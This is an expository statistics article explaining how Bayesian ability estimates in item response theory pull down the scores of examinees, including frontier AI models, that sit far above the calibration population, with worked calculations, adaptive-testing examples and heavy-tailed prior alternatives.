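# How Bayesian ability estimates pull down examinees far above the calibration population

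## How answers and a prior combine into an ability score

Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models for scoring tests. Each model calculates the chance of a correct answer from one number for the examinee's ability, θ, and a few numbers describing the item (a single question or task). Schools and armed forces have used such models to score people for decades, and evaluators of AI systems have recently adopted them. Scoring often combines the answers with a prior, which is the distribution of ability that the scorer assumes before seeing any answers. The prior usually describes the calibration population, the people or AI models whose earlier answers were used to estimate the item numbers. The prior mostly helps when an examinee resembles that population, but when an examinee is far above it, the prior pulls the score down toward the population's average. Statisticians call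 this shrinkage.

AI evaluation provides an example of how this mismatch can arise. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) used the published results of 102 language models (AI systems that generate text) on six standard question sets to estimate how hard each question is and how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. The study left out post-trained models, which get further training after the first long pass over text, because its aim was to follow models through that first pass. Suppose a frontier model of late 2026 answers nearly all the same questions correctly. On a scale where the 102 models average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, its answers may fit an ability of 4 about as well as an ability of 6, and hardly any of the 102 would be near either. The scorer still has to choose one number, and the choice of method matters much more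 here than it would for a 103rd model of the same kind.

### The two-parameter model

Hofmann and colleagues used the two-parameter logistic model, or 2PL:

P(θ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

P is the chance of a right answer. The difficulty b is the ability at which that chance is one half, and the discrimination a sets how sharply the chance rises around that point. If an item has a = 1.5 and b = 1, an examinee of ability 0 gets it right 18% of the time, one of ability 1 half the time, one of ability 2 about 82% of the time and one of ability 3 about 95%. The curve keeps flattening after that and never reaches 100%, nor does it reach zero at low abilities. Linacre (2002) points out in *Expected A Posteriori (EAP) Measures* that any examinee could therefore in principle produce any string of answers, and that even the most able could fail every item.

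The formula depends on ability and difficulty only through a(θ − b), so it does not fix the scale's zero or unit. Adding 10 to every ability and difficulty changes no predicted probability, and neither does doubling them all while halving the discriminations. The zero and unit therefore have to be chosen, usually by giving the calibration population a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Choi (2026), in *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth*, points out that this makes θ = 0 a statement about other examinees. Partchev (2004), in *A visual guide to item response theory*, considers two groups of very different ability whose tests are calibrated separately. If the software sets each group's mean to 0, it pushes down the abler group's ability estimates and the difficulties of that group's items. A score of 1.2 then represents a different ability on each scale.

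A scorer who adopts the standard normal prior, a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, in effect assumes that the new examinee comes from the same population as the old ones. Under this assumption, about 68% of examinees lie between −1 and 1, about one in 740 lies above 3, and about one in 32,000 lies above 4.

Evaluators sometimes use a prior that does not match the ability scale. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, applied a standard normal prior to the "safety ability" of language models, meaning how reliably they respond safely to dangerous or hostile prompts. On one of their six question sets, 67 of the 77 models had abilities between 1.19 and 6.06. In a standard normal population, only about 12 in 100 would exceed 1.19. The fitting procedure also put a standard normal distribution on the item difficulties,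 which may have set the scale's zero. Whatever set the zero, the prior poorly described even the models used to calibrate the items.

### Three ways to turn answers into a score

Once calibration has supplied a and b for each item, scorers treat those numbers as known and look for the examinee's θ. Write x = 1 for a right answer and x = 0 for a wrong one. The likelihood is the probability of the whole answer pattern at a given ability:

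L(θ) = product over items of P(θ)^x × (1 − P(θ))^(1 − x)

Multiplying the items together like this assumes that, among examinees of the same ability, success on one item tells nothing about success on another.

The maximum likelihood estimate (MLE) is the θ at which L(θ) is highest. Partchev shows that in the 2PL, this is the ability at which the model's expected total of the discriminations of correctly answered items equals the examinee's actual total. The calibration population affects the calculation only through the item parameters.

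The other two estimates multiply the likelihood by the prior density f(θ). The product, rescaled so that it sums to one, is the posterior distribution: what the scorer should believe about θ after seeing the answers, granted the prior. The maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate is the peak of that distribution:

MAP = the θ that maximises f(θ) × L(θ)

With a normal prior of mean μ and variance σ², the MAP estimate solves

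sum over items of a(x − P(θ)) = (θ − μ)/σ²

For the MLE, the right-hand side is zero. The extra term grows with the distance from the prior mean, so a high θ estimate requires more right answers than it would under maximum likelihood. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) describes MAP as maximum likelihood with a penalty.

The expected a posteriori (EAP) estimate is the mean of the posterior distribution instead of its peak:

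EAP = ∫ θ f(θ) L(θ) dθ / ∫ f(θ) L(θ) dθ

A scorer can approximate the integrals with a short list of ability values. The scorer gives each value a weight from the prior, multiplies that weight by the likelihood at that value, and averages the values using these products as weights. In 1982 Bock and Mislevy recommended the method in *Adaptive EAP Estimation of Ability in a Microcomputer Environment*, partly because the small computers of the day could run it.

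Suppose a test has three items, all with a = 1 and with difficulties −1, 0 and 1, and the examinee gets the two easier ones right and the hardest wrong. A grid of seven points gives:

| Ability θ | Prior weight | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Share of the posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.0000 | 0.000 |
| −2 | 0.054 | 0.031 | 0.0016 | 0.007 |
| −1 | 0.242 | 0.118 | 0.0287 | 0.126 |
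| 0 | 0.399 | 0.267 | 0.1066 | 0.469 |
| 1 | 0.242 | 0.322 | 0.0779 | 0.342 |
| 2 | 0.054 | 0.226 | 0.0122 | 0.054 |
| 3 | 0.004 | 0.112 | 0.0005 | 0.002 |

Multiplying each ability by its share of the posterior and adding the products gives an EAP estimate of about 0.32. For the same answers, the MAP estimate is 0.30 and the MLE is 0.80. The two Bayesian estimates are nearly equal, as they often are, and both are much closer to 0 than the MLE, which uses only the answers. Three items provide very little evidence, so the prior influences the Bayesian estimates more than the answers do.

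Because the estimate is a weighted average of grid points, a grid from −3 to 3 can never produce an estimate above 3, whatever the examinee answers. Bock and Mislevy used that range for their illustrations and suggested about 80 points between −4 and 4 for real populations. The wider grid covers nearly everyone in a standard normal population, but not an examinee at 5.

### How much a test can tell at a given ability

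Test information measures how precisely a set of items locates an examinee. In the 2PL it is a sum over the items:

I(θ) = sum of a² × P(θ) × (1 − P(θ))

The inverse square root of the information, 1/√I(θ), approximates the standard error of the MLE. For the three-item test, the information at the MLE is 0.58, so the standard error is about 1.3, which is larger than the standard deviation of the calibration population.

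An item gives the most information about an examinee who has an even chance of passing it, and the information drops quickly at higher and lower abilities. The example item with a = 1.5 and b = 1 contributes 0.56 at ability 1, 0.10 at ability 3 and 0.024 at ability 4. Reducing the standard error to 0.3 would take about 20 such items for an examinee at ability 1 and about 450 for an examinee at ability 4. Strong examinees need hard items, and Magis and Raîche (2012) note in *Random Generation of Response Patterns under Computerized Adaptive Testing* that an item bank (the stock of calibrated items from which a test is drawn) cannot support very high estimates without them.

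The item curves are also less well estimated at very high abilities. Partchev compares calibration to looking at the curves through a window. If the examinees are normally distributed, the window shows abilities from about −3 to 3, and the view is already blurred outside −2 to 2 because so few examinees are that far from the average. The model's probabilities at ability 4 therefore rest mostly on the assumption that the curves keep their logistic shape.

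A normal prior with variance σ² adds 1/σ² to the test information I(θ), so the standard error of a MAP estimate is 1/√(1/σ² + I(θ)). A standard normal prior therefore adds 1 unit of information, which is modest on a long, well-matched test but large wherever the items provide little information.

### Adaptive tests

An adaptive test uses the information formula to choose its items. In Magis and Raîche's scheme, the test starts from an assumed ability, usually the prior mean of 0, with an item that is informative there. After each answer, the software re-estimates the ability and presents the unused item that is most informative at the new estimate. The test ends when it reaches a set length or the standard error falls below a set limit, and a final estimate becomes the score. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) follows the same plan for language models, with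 a variant of the 2PL that allows for lucky guesses. Its procedure starts with the item whose difficulty is nearest to 0, then picks at random among the five most informative. It updates the estimate by EAP and stops when the standard error is small enough, with a minimum of 30 items and a maximum of 500. A strong examinee's estimate starts too low in such a test and has to rise. Bock and Mislevy also warned that estimates that start near the middle tend to stop somewhat short of an extreme ability.

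### Why testers adopted priors

Maximum likelihood gives no usable estimate for a perfect score, because the likelihood keeps rising with θ and the MLE is infinite. In the three-item example, a perfect score has a finite MAP estimate of 0.93 and a finite EAP estimate of 0.96. The problem is worst in adaptive tests, where the software needs a usable estimate to choose the second item, but the 2PL's MLE after a single answer is always positive or negative infinity. Magis and Raîche give this as the reason adaptive tests often avoid maximum likelihood in their early stages. Li and colleagues chose EAP because it is stable when there are few answers, and Spagliardi and colleagues justify their prior by the shrinkage it provides early in the test.

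Bock and Mislevy counted it as a merit that MAP and EAP return only values that could plausibly have come from the prior. This is sensible for a test of army recruits, because an extreme score is far more likely to reflect chance than exceptional ability. The same property is a defect when the examinee comes from a population the prior doesn't describe.

Priors also reduce the average error. Choi simulated 2,000 examinees answering 20 items, in each of 20 runs, on an ability scale from 0 to 1. The typical error (root mean square) was 0.084 for EAP, 0.085 for MAP and 0.093 for MLE, and MAP beat MLE in all 20 runs. But the priors biased scores at both ends of the scale, where bias is the average difference between estimate and true ability over repeated tests. In the top fifth by true ability, EAP scores were too low by 0.036 on average and MAP scores by 0.019, while the MLE had almost no bias.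 In the bottom fifth, EAP and MAP scores were too high. The sizes of these errors do not carry over to the 2PL, whose scale is unbounded, but a prior usually has the same effect of reducing the scatter of scores while adding a slight bias.

Testers could accept the pull toward the prior mean because it shrinks as answers accumulate. Bock and Mislevy simulated an adaptive test for one examinee with a true ability of −0.5, and after 20 items the posterior and the likelihood were almost indistinguishable. *Simplicity Above Elegance* (2026) describes a simulation that included examinees as far out as −2 and 2. Under a standard normal prior, their average MAP and EAP scores essentially matched their true abilities once the tests were long. Both results concern examinees within the range the items covered, where each additional item still added information.

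### Kelley's formula

Shrinkage is older than IRT. The statistician Truman Kelley's textbook of 1947 already contained a rule for improving on a raw test score:

estimate = reliability × score + (1 − reliability) × group mean

Reliability is the share of the variation in observed scores that reflects true differences between examinees, and the rest is measurement error. Brennan (2012), in *Regressed Score Estimates and Inconsistencies with Classical Test Theory*, explains that every examinee keeps the observed score when reliability is 1 and receives the group mean when it is 0, because the test then provides no information about how examinees differ.

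Brennan notes that people often read the formula in Bayesian terms, and the correspondence is exact when true scores and errors are normally distributed. The prior is then the distribution of the group's true scores, with variance T, and the test score has error variance E. The posterior mean weights the score and the group mean by their precisions, 1/E and 1/T, so the weight on the score is T/(T + E), which is the reliability. On an IRT scale with prior variance 1 and test information I, the error variance is 1/I and the weight on the answers is I/(I + 1), which is 0.5 when I is 1 and 0.9 when I is 9. Bock and Mislevy found this pattern in EAP scores from simulated adaptive tests with a reliability of at least 0.9. Out to about 2.5 standard deviations from the mean, the average estimate rose almost linearly with true ability, with a slope equal to the reliability. Further out, test information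 tends to fall, which lowers the weight on the answers.

The formula's advantage is smaller errors. If V is the variance of observed scores and r the reliability, the error variance drops from V(1 − r) to Vr(1 − r), so at a reliability of 0.8 it falls by a fifth. Brennan considers the drawbacks substantial. The estimates are biased for everyone away from the mean, and an examinee has a different estimate for each group they belong to. Regressing men's scores towards the men's average and women's towards the women's will generally give a man and a woman with the same observed score different estimates.

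The disagreement comes from taking two different averages. The first is over all the members of a group with mean 0 who scored 2 on a test. If the group has the assumed distribution, Kelley's estimate is right for them on average, because the lucky ones among them outnumber the unlucky. The second is over many tests of one person in that group whose true score is 2, and that person's estimates will average less than 2. Bock and Mislevy state both results for EAP: no estimator has a smaller mean squared error over the population, and the estimate is biased at any ability other than the population mean. The first result gives a testing agency a reason to use the prior, but it holds only for examinees who come from the population that the prior describes.

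## One strong examinee scored against a weaker population

Consider an examinee with a true ability of 4 and a scorer who uses the standard normal prior. The test has 30 items, all with discrimination 1 and difficulty 2. An average member of the calibration population would pass about 12% of them, but for this examinee they are easy:

P(4) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2)) = 0.881

The expected number right is therefore 26.4 out of 30. Nobody can get 26.4 items right, but using the expected number removes chance from the example. The MLE at that score is exactly 4, so any shortfall in the Bayesian estimate comes from the prior. On a real test the examinee might get 26 right, for an MLE of 3.87, or 27, for an MLE of 4.20.

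### The size of the pull

Kelley's formula gives a quick approximation. Suppose the answers alone would place the examinee at θ on average. With test information I, prior mean μ and prior standard deviation σ, the weight on the answers is σ²I/(1 + σ²I), and the rest goes to the prior mean. The average estimate is

(σ²I × θ + μ) / (1 + σ²I)

and subtracting θ gives the bias:

bias ≈ −(θ − μ) / (1 + σ²I)

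Each of the 30 items contributes 0.881 × 0.119 = 0.105 to the information at ability 4, for a total of 3.15. The bias is then about −4/4.15, or −0.96, so the estimate is about 3.04.

The formula slightly overstates the downward pull because it treats the information as constant. In the 2PL, information rises as ability falls from 4 towards 2, where it peaks, so the answers carry more weight relative to the prior as the estimate falls.

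At the exact MAP estimate, the logarithm of the posterior has zero slope. The success probability P rises with ability at the rate aP(1 − P). A right answer therefore adds a(1 − P) to the slope of the log-likelihood, and a wrong answer subtracts aP. Both cases fit the single expression a(x − P). The logarithm of the normal prior has slope −(θ − μ)/σ². Setting the total to zero gives the condition from the previous section:

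sum over items of a(x − P(θ)) = (θ − μ)/σ²

In the example this becomes

26.4 − 30 × P(θ) = θ

At θ = 3 the left side is 26.4 − 21.9 = 4.5, so 3 is too low. At θ = 3.5 it is 26.4 − 24.5 = 1.9, so 3.5 is too high. The two sides are equal at θ = 3.23. Averaging the MAP estimate over every possible number right, weighted by its probability, gives a result within 0.02 of 3.23.

The approximation is exact in this example if I is the average information between the estimate and the true ability. That average is 4.17, so the shortfall is 4/5.17 = 0.77. *Simplicity Above Elegance* uses an expansion for long tests that replaces this average with the information at the true ability. With a normal prior, this expansion gives the same approximate formula. The replacement adds little error on a long test, where the estimate stays near the true ability.

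The next table repeats the calculation for other tests and priors, always with an examinee whose ability is 4. At each MAP estimate, the difference between the two expected scores equals the estimate divided by σ².

| Items | Prior σ | Expected right at ability 4 | Expected right at the MAP estimate | Difference | Approximate estimate | MAP estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 at difficulty 2 | 1 | 26.4 | 23.2 | 3.2 | 3.04 | 3.23 |
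| 100 at difficulty 2 | 1 | 88.1 | 84.4 | 3.7 | 3.65 | 3.69 |
| 30 at difficulty 4 | 1 | 15.0 | 11.5 | 3.5 | 3.53 | 3.52 |
| 30 at difficulty 2 | 2 | 26.4 | 25.5 | 0.9 | 3.71 | 3.73 |
| 30 at difficulty 2 | 3 | 26.4 | 26.0 | 0.4 | 3.86 | 3.87 |
| 30 at difficulty 0 | 1 | 29.5 | 27.2 | 2.3 | 1.39 | 2.27 |
| 30 at difficulty 6 | 1 | 3.6 | 1.0 | 2.6 | 3.04 | 2.60 |

Even with 100 items, the estimate is 0.31 below the examinee's true ability. Doubling the prior's standard deviation reduces the shortfall slightly more than adding 70 items does, but it makes estimates less accurate for examinees near the average.

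The standard error does little to reveal the problem. The scorer calculates it at the estimate, where the 30 items of difficulty 2 provide more information than they do at ability 4. The result is 1/√(1 + 5.26) = 0.40, so the true ability lies almost two reported standard errors above the score.

### How gains shrink

The same calculation for a range of abilities, on the 30 items at difficulty 2 with the standard normal prior, gives:

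| True ability | Expected right | MAP estimate | Shortfall | Reported gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.6 | 0.00 | 0.00 | |
| 1 | 8.1 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 15.0 | 1.76 | 0.24 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 21.9 | 2.60 | 0.40 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 26.4 | 3.23 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 28.6 | 3.60 | 1.40 | 0.38 |
| 6 | 29.5 | 3.78 | 2.22 | 0.18 |

Examinees with true abilities of 3 and 5 score about 2.60 and 3.60, so a true gain of 2 appears as a gain of 1. Between 0 and 2, the same true gain appears as 1.76. If each AI model in a series were exactly one unit more able than the one before, progress on this test would appear to slow sharply after the fourth model. Scores also can't exceed 3.90, the score for answering every item correctly.

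The compression of a small gain follows from differentiating the MAP condition:

reported gain / true gain = I(true ability) / (I(estimate) + 1/σ²)

The ratio is 0.75 at a true ability of 3, 0.50 at 4 and 0.26 at 5. The numerator falls as true ability rises further above the items' difficulty, while the estimate stays in a region where the items are still highly informative. The approximate formula fails badly here, giving a lower estimate for the examinee at 5 (2.88) than for the examinee at 4 (3.04), whereas the exact MAP estimate always rises with the expected score.

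Any set of EAP scores is somewhat compressed, even when the examinees fit the prior perfectly. *Group-Level Inference with Micro-Assessments* (2026) gives the variance of the EAP scores as the population variance minus the average posterior variance. If the population variance is 1 and the average posterior variance is 0.2, the scores have a variance of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.89. Gains within such a population are underestimated by about a fifth on average, compared with half for the examinee who goes from 3 to 5.

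### Easy items and adaptive tests

Easy items make the pull worse because strong examinees of very different ability get nearly the same score on them. On 30 items at difficulty 0, the expected score is 29.5 for an examinee at ability 4 and 29.9 for one at ability 6. Under the standard normal prior, ability 4 is about 22,000 times as probable as ability 6. A difference of less than half an item cannot outweigh that and barely moves the estimate. On 30 items at difficulty 4, the expected scores are 15.0 and 26.4, so the responses counter the prior much more strongly.

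Items that are far too hard cause a similar problem. Thirty items at difficulty 6 give the same information at ability 4 as thirty at difficulty 2, but the MAP estimate is 2.60 with the harder items and 3.23 with the easier ones. The prior pulls the estimate down from 4, away from the harder items and towards the easier ones. Items give more information the closer their difficulty is to the estimate, so the easier items limit the drop more.

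An adaptive test tries to match item difficulty to ability by choosing items near its running estimate. When that estimate is too low, the items are too easy and provide little evidence to correct it. Suppose the bank has an item with discrimination 1 at every difficulty, and the software always picks the one that matches the current MAP estimate. The first item has difficulty 0. The estimate is 0.40 after one right answer, 0.74 after two, 1.04 after three and 1.30 after four. The examinee at 4 has an 88% chance of getting all four right. The fourth item, at difficulty 1.04, gives less than a fifth as much information about this examinee as an item at difficulty 4 would.

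The estimate climbs and the problem fades over a long test with enough hard items, but the problem persists when the test is short or the bank runs out of hard items. *Bayesian model-averaging stochastic item selection for adaptive testing* (2025) criticises the usual selection rule for relying on a single ability estimate that is imprecise early in a test, and describes alternatives that average each item's information over the current posterior. These alternatives account for uncertainty about the examinee and would rate hard items somewhat higher, but averaging over a posterior that is too low will still favour items that are too easy.

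### Why the mean and the peak differ

The EAP estimate for the worked case is 3.26, slightly above the MAP estimate of 3.23. The likelihood on easy items falls slowly as ability rises, so the posterior has a longer upper tail, which pulls its mean (EAP) above its peak (MAP). With 30 items at difficulty 0, the skew is stronger, and the estimates are 2.35 for EAP and 2.27 for MAP. With items at difficulty 4, the skew reverses, and the EAP estimate of 3.51 is slightly below the MAP estimate of 3.52. Choosing EAP over MAP recovers very little of the ability that the prior removes in any of these cases.

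Miyata and Yanagimoto (2024), in *Priors for Reducing Asymptotic Bias of the Posterior Mean*, derived a formula that separates the causes. They expanded the bias of the posterior mean for large amounts of data. For a 2PL test with a normal prior, their result becomes

EAP bias ≈ [−(θ − μ)/σ² − I′/I] / I

where I′ is the rate at which the test information changes with ability. The first term is the pull of the prior. The second is positive for a strong examinee on easy items, where information falls as ability rises, and so it pushes the estimate up. Half of that push is already in the MLE, which, as Ogasawara (2014) notes in *Estimation of Ability Using Pseudocounts in Item Response Theory*, tends to come out too high when the true ability is above zero. The other half comes from the skew of the posterior. MAP keeps only the first half.

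In the worked case, the prior term of −4 outweighs the upward term, which is 0.76 for EAP and 0.38 for MAP. The formula puts the EAP bias at about −1.03, which shows that thirty items are too few for it to be accurate. *Priors for second-order unbiased Bayes estimators* (Sakai, Matsuda and Kubokawa, 2024) derives a similar bias formula that allows observations to follow different distributions, as answers to items of unequal difficulty do.

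### When a stronger examinee can score lower

On a single test with a single prior, shrinkage changes the distances between examinees but not their order. In the 2PL, the posterior depends on the answers only through the total discrimination of the items answered correctly, so examinees with a higher total receive higher MLE, MAP and EAP estimates. Jordan (2023), in *On Reverse Shrinkage Effects and Shrinkage Overshoot*, likewise notes that with a single ability, shrinkage estimates always reward correct answers and never reverse the order of examinees. A weaker examinee can still come out ahead by luck, but the order is then wrong under the MLE too.

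The guarantee no longer holds when examinees take different tests. Suppose examinee A, at ability 4, answers 30 items at difficulty 2, while examinee B, at ability 3.6, answers 100 items of the same difficulty. If each earns their expected total score, A's estimate is 3.23 and B's is 3.38. The prior lowers A's estimate by 0.77 and B's by only 0.22. Giving B harder items, or a prior with a higher mean, can have the same effect as giving B more items.

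Bock and Mislevy set two conditions for using EAP scores to choose between people competing for the same job. The scorer must use the same prior for everyone and measure everyone with the same precision. An adaptive test can meet the second condition by continuing until the posterior standard deviation is small enough. Bock and Mislevy recognised that some tests would run out of suitable items or time before reaching that point. They expected this to happen infrequently and suggested a correction for it. Early endings may be the usual outcome for an examinee far above the calibration population, because the bank runs out of suitable items at that level.

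Decisions based on a fixed cut-off can be wrong even when the ranking is correct. If a certificate requires a score of 3.5, the examinee at 4 fails with 30 items and passes with 100. Yang, Poggio and Glasnapp found in simulated adaptive tests that Bayesian estimators tended to place examinees in categories too close to the middle (*Effects of estimation bias on multiple-category classification*).

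### The examinee drawn at random

The case for shrinkage depends on how many examinees there are at each ability. Under the standard normal prior, people near ability 3 outnumber people near ability 4 by 33 to 1. Someone at 4 is about five times as likely as someone at 3 to get exactly 26 of the 30 items right. So among people with 26 right, those near 3 outnumber those near 4 by almost seven to one. Giving them all the MLE of 3.87 would overrate most of them.

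Over people drawn from the prior, the EAP estimate has the smallest mean squared error of any estimate. For any given answer pattern, if the scorer reports some number c, the expected squared error is the posterior variance plus (c − EAP)², which is smallest when c equals the EAP. Since this is true for every answer pattern, it is also true of the average.

The average includes losers, though. If Kelley's linear rule holds and the information is the same everywhere, shrinkage reduces an examinee's expected squared error only when

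|θ − μ| < √(2σ² + 1/I)

For σ = 1 and I = 3.15, the limit is 1.52. About 87% of a standard normal population lies within it and is estimated more accurately with the prior. The other 13% would do better under maximum likelihood, and their errors under the prior grow with distance from the mean. The scorer accepts this because nobody knows beforehand who they are. Using the prior is a reasonable risk when examinees are exchangeable, meaning that the scorer has no information that distinguishes one from another before the answers arrive.

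An examinee whom the scorer already knows to be much stronger is not exchangeable with the rest. The 33-to-1 ratio of people at 3 to people at 4 describes the calibration population, and doesn't show how common those levels are in a stronger group. With a prior centred on 4, the same 26.4 right answers give a MAP estimate of exactly 4. Jordan notes that the optimality results usually cited in defence of these estimates hold only if the prior matches the true distribution of ability, and that the people taking the test should differ only slightly from the calibration sample. Even with a correct prior, Jordan adds, the bias differs across ability levels and raises questions of fairness, which helps explain why psychologists and schools rarely use these estimates to assess individuals.

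A well-known baseball example shows both the benefit and the risk of shrinking estimates towards a group average. In 1975 Bradley Efron and Carl Morris took the batting averages of 18 players over their first 45 attempts of the 1970 season and predicted each player's average for the rest of it. Pericchi and Pérez (2026), in *Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis*, reanalysed the data and found that using each player's early average as the prediction gave a mean squared error three and a half times that of the normal-prior method. But Roberto Clemente, an outstanding hitter, had started at 0.400, and the normal prior lowered his prediction to 0.290, about four fifths of the way to the group average of 0.265. He actually hit 0.346 over the rest of the season. Efron later called the difficulty of protecting such cases the "Clemente problem".

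Clemente's early average was 0.054 above his later result, and the prior pulled the prediction down to 0.056 below it. The early averages alone also could not show who was exceptional, so any reason to treat Clemente differently had to come from outside those 45 attempts. Jay Johnstone, for example, started at 0.333 but hit 0.222 from then on, well below even the shrunken prediction of 0.277.

### Priors with heavier tails

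A normal prior makes extreme abilities so improbable that its correction grows without limit as the examinee gets further from the mean. Pericchi and Pérez point out that widening the prior does not change this pattern, because it reduces the shrinkage by the same proportion for everyone. Fúquene, Cook and Pericchi (2009), in *A Case for Robust Bayesian Priors with Applications to Clinical Trials*, say that the standard convenient priors take no account of conflict between the prior and the data.

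Pericchi and Pérez replaced the normal prior with two heavier-tailed distributions, which give more probability to extreme values. Both had the same quartiles as the normal, so the middle half of the population covered the same range. The double exponential prior's density falls off exponentially on each side of the centre, and its pull on a distant estimate approaches a fixed size. The Cauchy prior's density falls off much more slowly, and its pull weakens as the estimate gets farther from the centre.

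The same two priors can replace the standard normal in the MAP condition. When a = 1, the right-hand side is the number of right answers that the prior cancels. At the examinee's estimate it is 3.2 for the normal, 1.0 for the double exponential and 0.5 for the Cauchy. The resulting MAP estimates on the 30 items at difficulty 2 are:

| True ability | Normal prior | Double exponential prior | Cauchy prior |
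|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 1.76 | 1.86 | 1.87 |
| 4 | 3.23 | 3.71 | 3.85 |
| 6 | 3.78 | 4.90 | 5.48 |

The estimate for the examinee at 4 recovers most of the lost ability, but the estimate for the examinee at 0.5 is pulled more strongly towards zero. Pericchi and Pérez also found this stronger pull near the centre when they varied the distance between a single observation and the prior mean. For the baseball players near the average, the three priors gave almost the same predictions.

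The Cauchy prior raised the prediction for Clemente to 0.314 and reduced the mean squared error over the 18 players by 5%. Versions that also estimated the prior's centre and spread reduced the error by 7%. The 80% prediction intervals of the Cauchy-based models included Clemente's later average, while those of the normal models did not. But the simpler Cauchy model's improvement comes entirely from Clemente. Its squared errors for the other 17 players add up to about 6% more than those of the normal prior. The data support the claim that heavy tails protect an exceptional case from too much shrinkage, but give little reason to expect better accuracy for everyone else. *Multivariate limited translation hierarchical Bayes estimators* similarly reports that estimators that cap the shrinkage outperform ordinary ones when the true value lies far from the overall average.

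A scorer can also choose a heavy-tailed prior because some errors matter more than others. Pericchi and Pérez show that a scorer can keep the normal prior and give more weight to squared errors on exceptional cases. If the weight is the ratio of the Cauchy density to the normal density, the best estimate is the posterior mean under the Cauchy prior. A scorer who believes the normal prior is correct might therefore still use the Cauchy prior, because misjudging the strongest examinees would be especially harmful.

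O'Hagan and Pericchi, in *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution*, review proofs that, with suitable tails, a model increasingly disregards one of two conflicting sources of information as they move apart. The simplest proofs concern one observation of one unknown quantity, and O'Hagan and Pericchi warn that the results do not yet cover models as complex as those in routine use. Ability tests have a further difficulty, because the items provide less information as the examinee's ability rises further above their difficulty. In the table, the shortfall under the Cauchy prior grows from 0.15 at ability 4 to 0.52 at ability 6 because the prior's pull weakens more slowly than the information from the items.

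### Tests that measure several abilities

With a single ability, a normal prior always moves the estimate towards the prior mean. Jordan shows that this can fail when a test measures several abilities, and calls the result reverse shrinkage. In Jordan's example, an IQ test measures numerical and verbal ability, both with a prior mean of 100. The MLEs are 112 and 104. Adding the prior changes them to 108 and 106, so the verbal estimate moves away from the mean.

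The cause is that some items draw on both abilities. When the prior pulls the numerical estimate down, the model no longer accounts for the right answers on those shared items, and raising the verbal estimate makes up part of the difference. One set of values that reproduces Jordan's numbers puts the information, in units of the prior's own precision, at 4 for numerical ability, 5 for verbal ability and 4 for their overlap. The numerical estimate falls by 4 and the verbal estimate rises by 2. The two MAP conditions then balance:

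numerical: 4 × 4 − 4 × 2 = 8 = 108 − 100

verbal: 4 × 4 − 5 × 2 = 6 = 106 − 100

The estimate can even cross the mean, which Jordan calls overshoot. Another hypothetical examinee has MLEs of 105 and 99 on two skills but Bayesian estimates of 103 and 101, so the second estimate moves from below average to above average.

Jordan ran simulations based on published tests to see how common this is. One used a 25-task working-memory battery that measures three uncorrelated abilities. In about 38% of simulated cases, at least one ability estimate moved away from the prior mean. The movements were mostly small, averaging 0.035 of a population standard deviation at the weaker of two levels of shrinkage, though a few reached 0.17. About 6% of cases included an estimate that crossed the mean. Another used a 12-item health questionnaire that measures three correlated traits. Some answer patterns have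 no finite MLE, so Jordan compared a weaker prior with a stronger one. The stronger prior moved at least one estimate further from the mean in 47% of cases.

For an examinee who is exceptional in one skill and ordinary in another, the prior can understate the first and overstate the second. Using a flat prior for the second ability does not prevent this. Jordan proves that reverse shrinkage always occurs when there are two abilities, every item draws on both, both MLEs are above the mean, and one ability has a normal prior while the other has a flat one. In the linear model that Jordan uses for IQ tests, reverse shrinkage cannot occur if each item measures only one ability and the prior treats the abilities as independent with equal variances. If the prior correlates the abilities, it can occur even when each item measures only one.

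## Simulated tests of examinees at and beyond the extremes

The calculations so far gave each examinee exactly the expected score, but a simulated test includes chance. A program assigns an examinee a true ability, draws right and wrong answers with the probabilities the model gives, scores them, and repeats the process many times. The bias is the average estimate minus the true ability, and the spread of the estimates shows how much of the remaining error is due to chance.

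### Adaptive tests out to three standard deviations

Bock and Mislevy simulated 100 adaptive tests at each ability from −3 to 3, in steps of 0.2, under three stopping rules, which ended the test when the posterior standard deviation reached 0.4, 0.3 or 0.2. The prior was standard normal, and the items followed a three-parameter model, which adds a chance of guessing right (here 0.2) to the 2PL. Instead of drawing from a fixed item bank, the program created a new item after each answer, with the most informative difficulty for the current ability estimate, so a strong examinee could never run out of hard items.

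If a test stops at a posterior standard deviation of s, its reliability is 1 − s², and Kelley's formula predicts that an examinee at ability θ will lose s²θ on average. The predicted losses under the three rules are 0.32, 0.18 and 0.08 at ability 2, and 0.48, 0.27 and 0.12 at ability 3.

The simulated averages followed this pattern closely under the two stricter rules, whose reliability is about 0.9 or higher. Bock and Mislevy concluded that the bias under these rules was at most about 0.1 for 95% of the population and became appreciable only for more extreme abilities. That figure fits the strictest rule better than the middle one, which already lowers the estimate for an examinee at ability 2 by about 0.2.

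Reducing the bias takes more items. Under the middle rule, about half of 500 simulated tests finished within 24 items, 95% within 30 and all within 38. Tightening the limit from 0.3 to 0.2 raises the information the items must provide from about 10 to 24, so the test needs well over twice as many items. Bock and Mislevy thought this practical only with a large item pool and generous testing time.

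The highest ability in the study is 3, which is also the top of its scoring grid, so estimates there could be too low but never too high. If the same formula held further out, with a wider grid and equally well-matched items, the estimate for an examinee at 4 would be 0.36 too low under the middle rule. That is about half the shortfall of 0.77 on the 30 items of difficulty 2, so even an unlimited supply of hard items would leave a noticeable shortfall at that precision.

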